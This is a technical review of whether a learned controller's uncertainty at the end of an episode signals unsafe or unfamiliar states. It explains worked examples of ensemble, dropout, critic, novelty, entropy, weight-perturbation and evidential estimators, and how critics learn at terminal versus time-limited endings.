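# Uncertainty at the end of control episodes as a sign of unsafe states

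## How control episodes end, and what makes a state unsafe or unfamiliar

A learned controller is a program that operates a machine or another program using behaviour learned from training data rather than hand-written rules. It may drive a car, move a robot arm or navigate a website. An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending, such as one drive across town or one attempt to pick up a cup. Many controllers can also output a number at every step that estimates their uncertainty. If that number reliably rose in the last steps of runs that went wrong, engineers could sort bad endings from good ones without watching every run.

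At each step, the controller receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. For a car, the state might include position, speed and camera images, and an action might be pressing the brake. The rule that turns states into actions is the controller's policy, and the recorded states and actions of one episode form a rollout. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probability of each next state. Each step can also earn a reward rₜ. The return of an episode is the sum G = Σ γᵗrₜ, where the discount factor γ is at most 1, and later rewards count for less when γ is below 1.

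The two main ways to train such a policy are reinforcement learning and imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the controller tries actions, often in a simulator, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the return. In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task, and a network learns to reproduce the action the demonstrator took in each state. Reinforcement learning data usually contain many crashes because the controller learns by trial and error, while data from competent demonstrators contain very few.

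### Goal, failure and time limit

The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a guide to the reinforcement-learning software Gymnasium, uses "termination" only for endings that the task defines, such as success, failure or a robot falling over. Truncation is an ending imposed from outside the task, usually by a time limit. Without the interruption, a truncated episode would have continued from its last state. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argued in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* for keeping the two apart, mainly because confusing them corrupts the controller's learned estimates of future reward.

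The labels need some care. A time limit that belongs to the task, like the clock in a timed game, counts as termination. The same guide counts a robot leaving its permitted area as truncation, although a car that leaves the road has clearly failed. Older recordings may not show why an episode ended. Before version 0.26 of Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, the main signal was a single "done" flag, and the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that many programs ignored the separate field that gave the reason.

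In some standard tasks, nearly every episode ends at a time limit. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) describes simulated runners with a default limit of 1,000 steps. Tasks such as Hopper and Humanoid can also end earlier, typically when the runner falls, but HalfCheetah runs until the limit. High uncertainty at its last step would therefore be no more informative about the ending than high uncertainty at step 700.

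Reaching the goal or colliding is informative in itself, but a timeout means only that neither happened in time. At least three different situations can lead to a timeout.

A controller may be stuck when its episode ends. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained a controller to cross a small grid-world island without entering the water. Early penalties for entering the water made it so cautious that it moved back and forth between two squares near its start until the 100-step limit. Those squares were safe, and the controller had visited them more than almost any others. In *RoboARC* (2026), a set of physical puzzles for robots, 42 to 56% of each agent's failed runs with timing data were stuck on a single step, which had taken up at least a third of the run and included at least three failed attempts. The recorded endings varied much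 more between agents than this share did, so they partly reflect each agent's habits. Three agents used up their whole budget in 82 to 94% of their failed runs. Another three did so in only 1 to 14% and mostly gave up, usually saying that time was running out.

An episode may also end in failure because the controller is slow. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) compares robot policies that imitate better human operators with policies that imitate worse ones. Any completion after the benchmark's 25-second limit counts as a failure, and on one task, Square, late completions account for most of the measured gap between the two groups. The paper recommends reporting success across several time limits, or successes per unit of execution time.

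An episode scored as a failure may have been close to success, or held up by something unrelated to the robot's state. *Body and Soul* (2026) reports ten runs that were scored as failures because the planning software exceeded its 180-second limit. With 600 seconds, two of the ten succeeded and eight still failed, though ten runs is a tiny sample.

Many studies count any uncompleted task as a failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), for example, defines a failed episode as one whose return stays below a threshold. It also distinguishes flagging a failed episode from finding the moment the policy failed. A study using this definition could find higher uncertainty in failed episodes without showing that any of the controllers had entered a dangerous state.

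An episode can also reach its time limit with an excellent return but end in an unsafe state. Pardo and colleagues gave a simulated hopping robot its remaining time as an input, and it learned to dive forward just before the limit to gain distance, so the episode ended while it was falling.

### Failure states and unsafe states

A failure state is itself a failure, such as a collision or a fall. An unsafe state is either a failure state or a state from which failure will follow whatever the controller does.

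Take a car that drives at 10 m/s (36 km/h) straight at a wall and can brake at 5 m/s². Leave steering aside. Its stopping distance is

v² / (2a) = 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m.

A car travelling at 10 m/s with maximum braking of 5 m/s² is safe 15 m from a wall, since full braking stops it 5 m short. At 6 m it can no longer avoid a crash, because even under full braking it hits the wall at √(10² − 2 × 5 × 6) ≈ 6.3 m/s. The failure state is contact with the wall, but the car is unsafe from the 10 m mark onward. At constant speed, it passes that mark one second before impact.

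If the controller picks an action ten times a second and the speed stays constant, it makes about ten decisions between the 10 m mark and the wall, the last of them roughly 1 m from the wall. The final-step estimate, which is the uncertainty at the last decision before an episode ends, describes that last metre. It may be good evidence that something went wrong, but a warning in time to brake would have to come before the 10 m mark, at least a second before impact.

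Whether a state is unsafe depends on speed and grip as well as position. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s and 40 m from 20 m/s. On ice, where it might manage only 1 m/s², it needs 50 m even from 10 m/s. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, contrast a car at 80 km/h that is 1 m from the curb with one that is 1 km away and has plenty of options left. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives the example of a fast car on a slippery road that hits an obstacle despite maximum braking.

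*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) defines unsafe states exactly. A state is unsafe if it is a safety violation or is irrecoverable, meaning that it is not itself a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. The engineer lists the violations but not the irrecoverable states, because listing those would require knowing how the system moves. The paper assumes that a violation follows an irrecoverable state within a fixed number of steps. For a car, the time it needs to stop determines how far ahead a planner must look, which is two seconds in the wall example.

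Other authors use these words differently. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) note in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* that the literature is inconsistent about "safe states". They call a robot that is stumbling beyond recovery "safe" until it hits the ground, and describe its condition as "unviable". Mani and colleagues use "unsafe" for the states to be avoided themselves, but also call driving in the wrong lane inherently unsafe. By the definition above, a car in the wrong lane is at risk but not yet unsafe if it can still steer back.

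Whether a state is unsafe depends on what the best possible controller could still do from there, and the actual controller may be much worse. A car 30 m from the wall is in a safe state if it could still stop in time, even if its controller will never brake and the car will crash. Uncertainty that rises at 30 m might therefore predict failure well without being a sign of an unsafe state.

### Unfamiliar states and two kinds of uncertainty

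An unfamiliar state is one unlike those in the training data. The usual technical term is out-of-distribution, which *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) uses for inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training inputs, though it warns that machine learning has no well-defined notion of the term. Deciding how different a state must be to count is still a matter of judgement. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that a model can also have gaps within the range of conditions that engineers designed the system for, such as a traffic sign it never properly learned.

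Whether a state is familiar depends on the controller and its training data. Two cars with identical brakes, both 6 m from the same wall and approaching it at 10 m/s, are equally unsafe, but the state may be familiar to one controller and new to the other. More training can make a state familiar, but it doesn't shorten the car's stopping distance.

The two kinds of uncertainty only partly match this division. More data would reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data or other knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world or the sensors. Badings and colleagues illustrate both with a car. If a driver presses the accelerator with the same force twice, the car reaches slightly different speeds, which is aleatoric uncertainty. If the car's mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg, that uncertainty is epistemic, because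 weighing the car would reduce it.

If the car in the wall example has that mass and its brakes deliver a fixed 5,000 N, the lightest possible car stops in 9.5 m and the heaviest in 10.5 m. Between those distances from the wall, the car is either safe or unsafe, but we can't tell which without knowing its mass more precisely. Randomness adds another kind of uncertainty. If the road surface varies from patch to patch, the car may have only some probability of stopping in time. To allow for such randomness, Eisele and colleagues count a state as viable when some policy keeps the system out of failure states for a set number of steps with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small tolerated risk.

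Aleatoric uncertainty can remain even in very familiar states. In a toy problem by Pardo and colleagues, a car waits behind a slow queue and may overtake, with an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. A controller could overtake a million times and learn these odds almost exactly. Its epistemic uncertainty would then be close to zero, but the next attempt would be just as dangerous.

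Epistemic uncertainty, then, is the kind that should be higher in less familiar states. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) lists higher epistemic uncertainty in environments very different from training as a desirable property of an estimator, but some popular estimators don't guarantee it.

### Four combinations, and the proposal under test

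Safety and familiarity can vary independently, which gives four cases for a car.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | Dry road from the training data, 60 m of clear space ahead at 10 m/s | Empty road under coloured festival lights that no training image contains, with normal grip |
| **Unsafe** | 6 m from a wall at 10 m/s, after hundreds of simulated crashes into such walls | Sliding on ice towards an overturned lorry, with neither ice nor lorry in the data |

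An ideal estimate of epistemic uncertainty is low in familiar states and high in unfamiliar ones. A passenger, however, cares whether a state is safe. Whether the estimate also separates safe states from unsafe ones depends on how often unsafe states are unfamiliar.

The proposal being tested is that high uncertainty at the end of an episode marks entry into an unsafe or unfamiliar region, and that low uncertainty marks a normal finish. The first half is easier to satisfy because a region that is unfamiliar but safe also counts. The festival lights would therefore be a hit, though someone trying to prevent crashes would call them a false alarm. The familiar crash into the wall counts against the proposal on any reading. So does the island controller's shuttling between two well-known squares, if its uncertainty there was low.

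Still, there is a decent reason to expect unsafe states to be unfamiliar. People who collect data on real machines avoid breaking them, so failures are rare in the data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses epistemic uncertainty as a proxy for hazards missing from the training data. One of its tasks is the block-stacking game Jenga, where a tower can fall in far more ways than any dataset will contain. If unsafe states are unfamiliar because the data contain few failures, the link between uncertainty and danger should be stronger for controllers trained on careful demonstrations than for those that crashed often while training in a simulator.

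Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe can cause false alarms. *SAFE* (2025), a work on failure detection for robots, notes that detectors of unfamiliarity treat any departure from past successes as a failure, and argues that a new task should not count as one merely for being new. *When World Models Lie* (2026) tested the filter of Seo and colleagues in conditions that had shifted since training. The filter had the lowest failure rate of the methods compared, but it classed so many states as unfamiliar, and therefore unsafe, that the robot often stalled and left the task undone. Eisele and colleagues define separate tests for whether the model is certain and whether the state is a failure, and require their controller to pass both.

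*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) sorts whole episodes in a similar way, by success or failure and by familiar or unfamiliar conditions. According to the paper, a useful score should be lowest for familiar successes, then rise through unfamiliar successes and familiar failures to unfamiliar failures. A score that measured only unfamiliarity would be higher for unfamiliar successes than for familiar failures, so comparing those two groups is the most direct way to check whether a score carries any information about failure beyond novelty.

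## How uncertainty is estimated in a learned controller

A neural network normally produces an output without an estimate of its uncertainty. A driving policy, for example, outputs a steering angle for a photograph of the open sea just as it does for a photograph of a road. Engineers can estimate uncertainty by comparing several outputs for the same input, measuring how far the input lies from the training data, or training the network to output an estimate itself. These estimates respond to different things, so one can jump at the last step of an episode while another stays flat.

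### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

An ensemble is a set of networks with the same structure, trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. Ensemble disagreement is the spread among their outputs. Training pushes the networks towards similar outputs where data are plentiful, but their outputs tend to differ more where data are scarce, because little constrains them there.

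Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built such an ensemble for a simulated robot that drives among pedestrians. At each step every network receives the same observation and outputs a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over actions, here a speed and a change of heading. Network k gives a mean action μₖ and a variance σₖ². With K networks, and μ̄ for the average of their means, the two kinds of uncertainty are

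epistemic uncertainty = (1/K) Σ (μₖ − μ̄)²

aleatoric uncertainty = (1/K) Σ σₖ².

The epistemic part is the variance of the ensemble members' mean actions, and the aleatoric part is the average of each member's action variance. Their sum is the total variance of an action drawn from a randomly chosen member.

Suppose five networks output mean heading changes of 0.10, 0.12, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.09 radians. Their average is 0.10, the squared deviations add up to 0.001, and dividing by five gives a variance of 0.0002. In another state, the same networks output 0.4, −0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and −0.2. The average is still 0.10, but the variance is 0.1, 500 times as large. A controller that executes the average action would turn by the same angle in both states, so only the spread distinguishes them. If each network also outputs a variance of 0.01 in both states, the aleatoric part stays at 0.01 while the total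 rises from 0.0102 to 0.11.

The aleatoric estimate is useful only if the network's variance can change with the observation. Standard versions of PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm) learn one variance for all observations, so Flögel and colleagues added an output layer for the variance. This made training unstable, because large variances led to random actions and then to bad updates, which could make performance collapse. To counter this, they capped the variance and added a penalty that pulls it towards a target value, more strongly as training proceeds. Their aleatoric estimate therefore depends on numbers they chose as well as on how noisy the world is.

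Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, and Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this after training. The controller runs each observation through the network K times, with different neurons off each time, and applies the same two formulas to the K outputs. Flögel and colleagues used a higher dropout rate for the estimates than for training. A higher rate spreads the outputs more, even in familiar states, so an uncertainty of 0.1 is meaningful only in comparison with values from the same network at the same dropout rate.

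An ensemble of K networks needs K rounds of training and K passes at every step, while dropout needs one round of training and K passes through the same network. Whether this much computation is practical depends on the size of the network. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, timed small networks that predict safety violations for a robot arm inserting a USB connector. A plain network took 2.4 milliseconds per decision, dropout 4.2 and an ensemble 8.2. The arm acted ten times a second, so even the ensemble used less than a tenth of the time available.

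The computing requirements are very different for vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from one such policy with scores from a two-policy ensemble. The second policy took about four hours of GPU time to pre-train. The slowest ensemble score took 38.8 minutes for 500 starting observations, or nearly five seconds each, which is too slow for a robot to compute at every step.

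Dropout and ensembles also have known theoretical weaknesses. Charpentier and colleagues point out that dropout estimates provably do not concentrate as data accumulate, although estimates of epistemic uncertainty should. They also note that, with a limited number of passes or networks, neither method guarantees meaningful values in extreme states. Keller and colleagues add that ensemble members often converge to similar functions, and that their spread can follow noise in the data more closely than the amount of data. Low disagreement is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it may seem, because the members may all have learned the same mistake.

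Flögel and colleagues also measured disagreement earlier in the network, in the internal features it computes from the observation. For dropout, they take the variance of each feature across the passes, scale it by the variance of a uniform distribution over the feature's range in training, and average the results, with more weight on the features that vary most. The result mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. For ensembles, they average the raw variances of the features. This average is harder to interpret because separately trained networks may use the same feature for different purposes, so it could be high even when all the networks output the same action.

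### Disagreement about rewards and about what happens next

A critic is a network that predicts future reward, from a state or from a state and an action. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used critics that predict the whole distribution of the return as a list of quantiles. With three quantiles, for example, a critic outputs the returns that the episode should fall below 25, 50 and 75% of the time. A wide gap between one critic's quantiles suggests that luck plays a large part, and a gap between two critics suggests a lack of data. For two critics with quantiles aᵢ and bᵢ, the estimates are

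epistemic uncertainty = ½ × average of (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

aleatoric uncertainty = covariance of aᵢ and bᵢ.

If one critic outputs the quantiles 2, 5 and 8 and the other outputs 6, 9 and 12, each pair differs by 4, so the epistemic uncertainty is ½ × 4² = 8. The aleatoric uncertainty is the covariance between the two lists. In both lists the outer quantiles lie 3 from the middle one, so the covariance is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. If further training moves the second critic's quantiles to 2, 5 and 8 as well, the epistemic uncertainty falls to zero and the aleatoric uncertainty stays at 6.

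Clements and colleagues use the covariance because the variance of a single critic's quantiles also includes that critic's own errors. They prove that this variance is a biased estimate of the randomness in the return. They compared the two estimates in a small grid world with a cliff, where a gust of wind knocked the controller off the ledge with 5% probability. A risk-averse controller that used the single-critic variance overestimated the randomness, took longer to settle on the safe path and fell more often during training than one that used the covariance.

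Critics are usually trained to match the reward just received plus a critic's prediction of all later rewards. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement among critics therefore measures uncertainty about this one-step target, not about the total return. The disagreement is still higher for actions the controller has rarely tried, but it may not reflect uncertainty about events several steps ahead.

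Uncertainty can also be estimated by comparing the predictions of several dynamics models, each of which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The calculation is the same as for actions, except that it uses the variance of the predicted positions and speeds. The computation grows with how far ahead the controller looks. Five models that each predict 20 steps need 100 passes for every plan the controller considers. If the controller has no dynamics model, several must be trained first.

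One of these three kinds of disagreement can be large while another is small. Suppose a car at 10 m/s is 12 m from a wall, on a shiny surface absent from the training data. Five policies may all output full braking, so disagreement about the action is zero. Five dynamics models may predict speeds after a tenth of a second that range from 9.5 m/s (if the surface grips like dry road) to 9.9 m/s (if it is as slippery as ice). Some of five critics may predict the return for stopping 2 m short of the wall and others the return for hitting it, which is about as large a difference as returns allow. At a fork between two equally good roads, the policies may split between left and right while the dynamics models agree about where each turn leads and the critics agree that both are worth the same.

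Disagreement about actions can therefore miss emergencies where one response is obviously best. Disagreement among dynamics models can miss unsafe states for a different reason. Shithil and Liu warn that a model trained on few unsafe interactions can make optimistic predictions in unfamiliar regions and classify unsafe actions as safe. If all the models are trained on the same data, they may make the same errors, and their disagreement would stay low.

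### Novelty scores

Novelty scores measure how much an observation differs from reference data, without using actions or rewards. Most of them work on the policy's embedding, the list of internal features that the policy computes from its images and sensor readings before it picks an action. The policy computes this embedding at every step anyway, so scoring it often takes little extra computation.

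Random network distillation uses two networks. Engineers give the first one random weights and never train it, so its outputs are arbitrary but fixed. They train the second to reproduce those outputs on the reference data. The score is the distance between the two outputs,

novelty = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖,

where g is the fixed network, f the trained copy and o the observation. Say that for a familiar view of a table the fixed network outputs (0.30, −0.70) and the copy (0.30, −0.69), an error of 0.01. For a view with an overturned box on the table, the fixed network outputs (0.90, 0.10), but the copy, which had no such example to learn from, still outputs (0.30, −0.70). The error is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.

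The detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* applies this method to the policy's embeddings. Because it reuses the policy's image-processing layers, it could be trained on only 50 successful episodes for each simulated task and 10 for each task on a real robot. These episodes were recordings of the policy at work rather than the demonstrations it had learned from. A high score therefore means that a state is unlike those in past successes, so a state that occurs in the demonstrations but in none of the successful episodes could also score high.

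Density scores estimate how common an embedding is. The same paper compares its detector with logpZO, which trains a generative network to turn random noise into realistic embeddings. To score a new observation, logpZO runs the network backwards to find the noise vector that would have produced the embedding, then takes the squared length of that vector. A vector of 64 independent standard Gaussian numbers has an average squared length of 64, so for a 64-number embedding a score near 64 is ordinary and a score of 150 is extremely unusual. Running the network backwards takes several passes. An alternative that needs less computation groups the reference embeddings into clusters and uses the distance from the new embedding to the nearest cluster centre as the score.

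Keller and colleagues measure distance with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance is small near its data and grows away from them. The formula is

u(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z),

where z is the new embedding, Z the reference embeddings, K the table of similarities among those reference embeddings, and λ a small constant. The similarity of two embeddings a distance d apart is k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), so the length ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. With only one reference embedding the formula shrinks to u = 1 − k²/(1 + λ). For λ = 0.001, the uncertainty is 0.001 at the reference embedding itself, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. Far from all the data it approaches 1.

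This score needs only one policy and leaves it unchanged. The faster of its two versions took 0.8 minutes to score the 500 starting observations, while the slowest ensemble score took 38.8 minutes. However, because the formula doesn't include actions, the score would still be low in a state where the demonstrators did contradictory things.

The reference data must also cover the point in the episode where novelty is measured, so measuring it at the last step requires reference data that contain last steps. For most of their experiments, Keller and colleagues wanted a score before the robot moved, so they used only the first observation of each demonstration. With that reference data, an ordinary successful ending could be rated as unfamiliar, because the cup is now in the box and the arm is somewhere else. For scores during an episode, they used every tenth frame of the demonstrations instead.

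All scores on embeddings depend on the policy embedding unfamiliar inputs differently from familiar ones. Sometimes a strange image gets almost the same embedding as an ordinary one, a problem known as feature collapse, and no formula applied afterwards can recover the difference. An engineer can also score each input separately to find out which one is new. When Keller and colleagues strongly paraphrased the written instruction, a score on the instruction alone separated the paraphrases from the originals perfectly, while scores on the raw camera features did no better than chance.

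### Entropy and variance of generated actions

Many recent robot policies generate a chunk of future actions at once. Diffusion and flow-matching policies, two common types, start from random numbers and refine them over several passes into a sequence of movements. Different starting numbers give different sequences for the same observation, and a monitor can use the differences among these sequences as an uncertainty estimate.

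When a controller acts in chunks, its last uncertainty estimate can also come several actions before the episode ends. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026), a simulated robot carries out all 10 actions of a chunk before it computes the next one, and a real robot carries out 16. The final estimate can therefore be up to 10 actions old in simulation and up to 16 on the real robot. Lee and Har also average the last five estimates into one failure score, so the last score in simulation can cover about 50 actions.

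Variance is a poor way to compare sampled sequences when there are several good ways to do the task. For example, a robot might be heading for an obstacle that it can pass on either side. Its planned sideways position is measured in metres, negative for left and positive for right, and the obstacle covers −0.6 to 0.6. A controller that has mastered both routes might generate ten samples, five at −0.9 and five at +0.9. An uncertain controller might spread its ten samples evenly from −0.9 to +0.9, at intervals of 0.2. Six of those ten would hit the obstacle, yet their variance is lower than that of the first controller's samples.

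The alternative to variance is entropy, which measures how many different places the samples fall into. Divide the space into cells, let p be the share of the samples in each occupied cell, and compute

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p.

With cells 0.2 m wide, centred on the positions above, the results are:

| Ten sampled positions | Variance (m²) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All at −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Five at −0.9, five at +0.9 | 0.81 | 1.0 |
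| One each at −0.9, −0.7, ... , +0.9 | 0.33 | 3.3 |

The controller that has mastered both routes has the highest variance of the three, more than twice that of the confused one. Entropy ranks them correctly. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* gives this as its reason for using what it calls action-chunk entropy. At each decision, its detector samples a batch of action chunks, calculates the entropy of the robot hand's predicted positions at each future step, and adds up the entropies over the chunk.

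Entropy reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Two equally likely routes still score one bit more than a single route, and four score two bits more, although nothing is wrong in either case. Entropy also doesn't depend on the distance between cells, so samples in ten neighbouring cells have the same entropy as samples in ten cells scattered across the room. With n samples, the score is capped at log₂ n bits for each future step. The detector drew 30 or 32 samples per decision on three tasks and 256 on two others, so the caps were about five and eight bits, and raw scores from the two groups are not directly comparable.

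The Gaussian split can also be misleading when there are two routes around the obstacle. Reinforcement learning may train some members of an ensemble to go left and others to go right. Their mean actions then differ widely, and the formula gives high epistemic uncertainty even though more data would not reduce the disagreement. The outputs 0.4, −0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and −0.2 from the earlier example could come from this kind of disagreement or from a lack of data, and their variance is 0.1 in both cases. Imitation learning can produce the opposite error. A Gaussian network trained on equal numbers of left and right demonstrations learns a large variance and a mean action of straight ahead, the average of the two. Five such networks would output almost the same mean action, so the formula would give low epistemic uncertainty even though that action drives into the obstacle.

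Another way to monitor generated actions is to compare consecutive chunks where they overlap. If a policy plans 16 actions but carries out only eight, the other eight cover the same moments as the first eight of the next chunk, and a large difference between them suggests erratic behaviour. The STAC detector compares the two distributions of sampled actions. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* found that STAC performed poorly when a task allowed several approaches. The samples cover several routes just before the robot commits to one, and only the chosen route just after, so the score jumps even though the decision is normal.

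Sampling from one policy also has a limit that no formula can fix, because every sample comes from the same trained weights. Keller and colleagues therefore class entropy scores as mainly aleatoric. These scores measure the spread of one function's outputs and, by design, can't measure uncertainty about whether training found the right function. They may still rise in unfamiliar states, but only as a side effect of how the network behaves there.

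### Small changes to the weights

Lee and Har estimate uncertainty about a policy's weights without training a second policy. They make copies of the trained policy with slightly altered weights and compare the actions the copies produce. They argue that these small changes should barely affect the action where the training data firmly determine what the policy does, but should make the copies disagree where the data determine it only loosely.

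A network stores its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. To each selected matrix W, the method adds a random change

ΔW = (σ/√d) A Bᵀ,

where d is the number of inputs to the matrix, σ sets the strength of the change, and A and B are narrow matrices of random Gaussian numbers. Multiplying two narrow matrices gives a full-sized one of low rank, which means that its entries follow a limited number of independent patterns, in this case at most 64. This saves memory. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 entries, the two narrow ones hold about 262,000 numbers between them, against 4.2 million for a change to every entry separately.

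At each decision, the original policy and four randomly altered copies each generate a chunk of actions from the same observation. The uncertainty estimate is the variance across the five versions, averaged over the chunk's steps and the action's dimensions. The robot carries out only the original policy's actions. Each copy's random changes stay the same for the whole episode, so it behaves like one consistent, slightly different policy. The method requires four extra passes per decision.

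All five copies also start from the same random numbers, whereas ordinary sampling keeps the weights fixed and varies the random numbers. In the two-routes example, the shared starting numbers would usually send all the copies round the same side, and the variance would stay low. But if those numbers were close to the divide between left and right, a small change to the weights could send some copies the other way.

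This method may not capture epistemic uncertainty well. Lee and Har start from a Bayesian account, in which epistemic uncertainty is the variance across all sets of weights that are plausible given the training data, but they change the weights at random without using those data. The method directly measures how sensitive the action is to the weights, and that sensitivity might be high at a delicate moment, such as closing a gripper, even when the policy has been trained on it thousands of times.

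The strength σ also needs tuning. The best value was 0.6 for the pretrained policy π₀.₅ and 0.05 for another, OpenVLA-OFT. On the real robot, the best value was 0.1, which gave an AUROC (the chance that a random failed episode scores higher than a random successful one) of 0.75. At σ = 0.3 the AUROC fell to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. The method needs no training, as Lee and Har say, but they used ten failed episodes to help choose σ for the real robot, which is a small sample for such a sensitive choice.

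### Evidential networks

An evidential network estimates its own uncertainty in a single pass by outputting the parameters of a distribution over possible predictions instead of one prediction. One example is Shithil and Liu's safety critic, which predicts the risk that an action will lead to a safety violation, such as excessive contact force, now or later in the episode, with later violations given less weight.

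For each state and action the critic outputs four numbers. The first, m, is its best estimate of the risk on a log-odds scale, where 0 stands for 50% and 2.2 for about 90%. The others, ν, α and β, describe how far the truth might lie from m. The epistemic uncertainty is

β / (ν(α − 1)).

The expression β/(α − 1) is the critic's estimate of the noise in its training targets. Dividing it by ν gives the epistemic uncertainty, so ν acts like a count of relevant observations. With α = 3 and β = 2, the estimated noise is 1. If ν is 50, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.02, as it would be for an average of 50 noisy measurements. If ν is 0.5, the epistemic uncertainty is 2.

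The training data contains no correct values for ν, so the network has to learn it from its prediction errors. The training procedure rewards predictions that fit the data and adds a penalty of |z − m|(2ν + α), where z is the target. The same error is therefore penalized more when ν is high, which indicates strong evidence. This works only on states that occur in the training data. The loss contains no term for a state unlike any of them, so the network must extrapolate to a low ν, which training never required it to do.

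Shithil and Liu tested whether the estimated uncertainty falls with more training data, as it should. They collected 200 episodes from one region where USB insertions fail, trained the critic on 10%, 50% and 100% of them, and measured its uncertainty on 50 other episodes. The uncertainty fell steadily, which dropout doesn't guarantee, according to Charpentier and colleagues. The test covers only one region and one task, and it is better evidence of how uncertainty changes as unsafe states become familiar than of how it behaves in states that stay entirely new. At 2.6 milliseconds per decision, the critic was nearly as fast as the plain network.

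This kind of critic estimates risk and epistemic uncertainty separately. For a car about to hit a familiar wall, a well-trained critic would give a risk close to 100% and low uncertainty. On an unknown surface, it might give a risk of 30% and high uncertainty. Shithil and Liu's robot switches to a recovery policy if either value passes its threshold, so the familiar crash would still trigger the switch despite the low uncertainty.

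### Detectors trained on labelled failures

A detector can also learn to predict failure directly. Engineers record many episodes, label each one a success or a failure, and train a network to predict the label from the policy's internal features. Lee and Har count *SAFE*, the robot failure detector from the previous section, among the methods that depend on such labels. The detector usually adds only a small network to the computation at each step, and most of the effort goes into collecting the failures. Lee and Har note that collecting them can be expensive and unsafe, and that the recordings may not include the kinds of failure that occur later.

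Such a detector estimates the probability of failure, not uncertainty. If its training prepared it for both cases, its output can be high in a familiar state where the policy regularly drops the cup and low in a new setting where the policy works well. In a state unlike its own training data, the detector is as unreliable as any other network. An output of 0.5 may mean that half of many similar episodes failed, or that the detector was trained on no similar episodes. Distinguishing the two would require an uncertainty estimate for the detector itself.

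## Theory: what an estimate can mean at the last step

An engineer can compute any of these estimates at any step of an episode, but critics learn differently at the end than at earlier steps.

### What a critic learns at an ending

A critic learns from one recorded step at a time. The training algorithm computes a target for the step and adjusts the critic so that its prediction moves towards that target. Pardo and colleagues give the usual one-step target as

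y = r, if the step ended in termination

y = r + γV(s′), in all other cases,

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the state it led to, and V(s′) is the critic's own prediction of the return from there. Using a prediction inside the target is known as bootstrapping. After a termination there is nothing more to earn, so the target is the final reward alone.

Suppose a car gets a reward of 1 for every step on the road and −100 for hitting a wall, with γ = 0.9. If the critic predicts a value of 8 for the next state, the target for an ordinary step is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. The target for the step that hits the wall is −100, because it doesn't include the critic's prediction for the state after the crash.

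The controller makes its last decision about a metre from the wall. One step later, the car is touching the wall. This is the terminal state, and the controller picks no action there. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard interface in which a program must reset the simulation at this point before taking another step. No recorded step therefore starts in a terminal state, and the targets for earlier steps don't use the critic's prediction for that state either. Five critics might give it values of −90, −40, 3, 12 and −70, and nothing in the training data would make them agree.

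After a success, such as when a cup already rests in its box, a critic's prediction is also extrapolation, so disagreement there may only mean that training never made the critics' predictions agree. Disagreement could still be lower after successes than after failures, for example if the cup in the box looks almost the same as it did one step earlier, while a wreck looks unlike anything in the data. But disagreement would then be a rough novelty score, and a score designed to measure novelty would be easier to interpret.

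Uncertainty is more reliable to measure at the last decision, because the critics have a training target there. That target contains no prediction that could differ between critics, so after enough examples of the same ending they should all output nearly the same number, whether the ending is a parked car or a crash.

### Why a time limit is different

An episode cut off by a time limit would have earned more rewards, so the target should still include the critic's prediction for the last state. Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish counts as a termination, the controller can cross the line so fast that it would crash just afterwards, like the hopping robot that dived at its time limit. If it counts as a truncation, the controller learns to drive as though the race continued, which is slower but safer.

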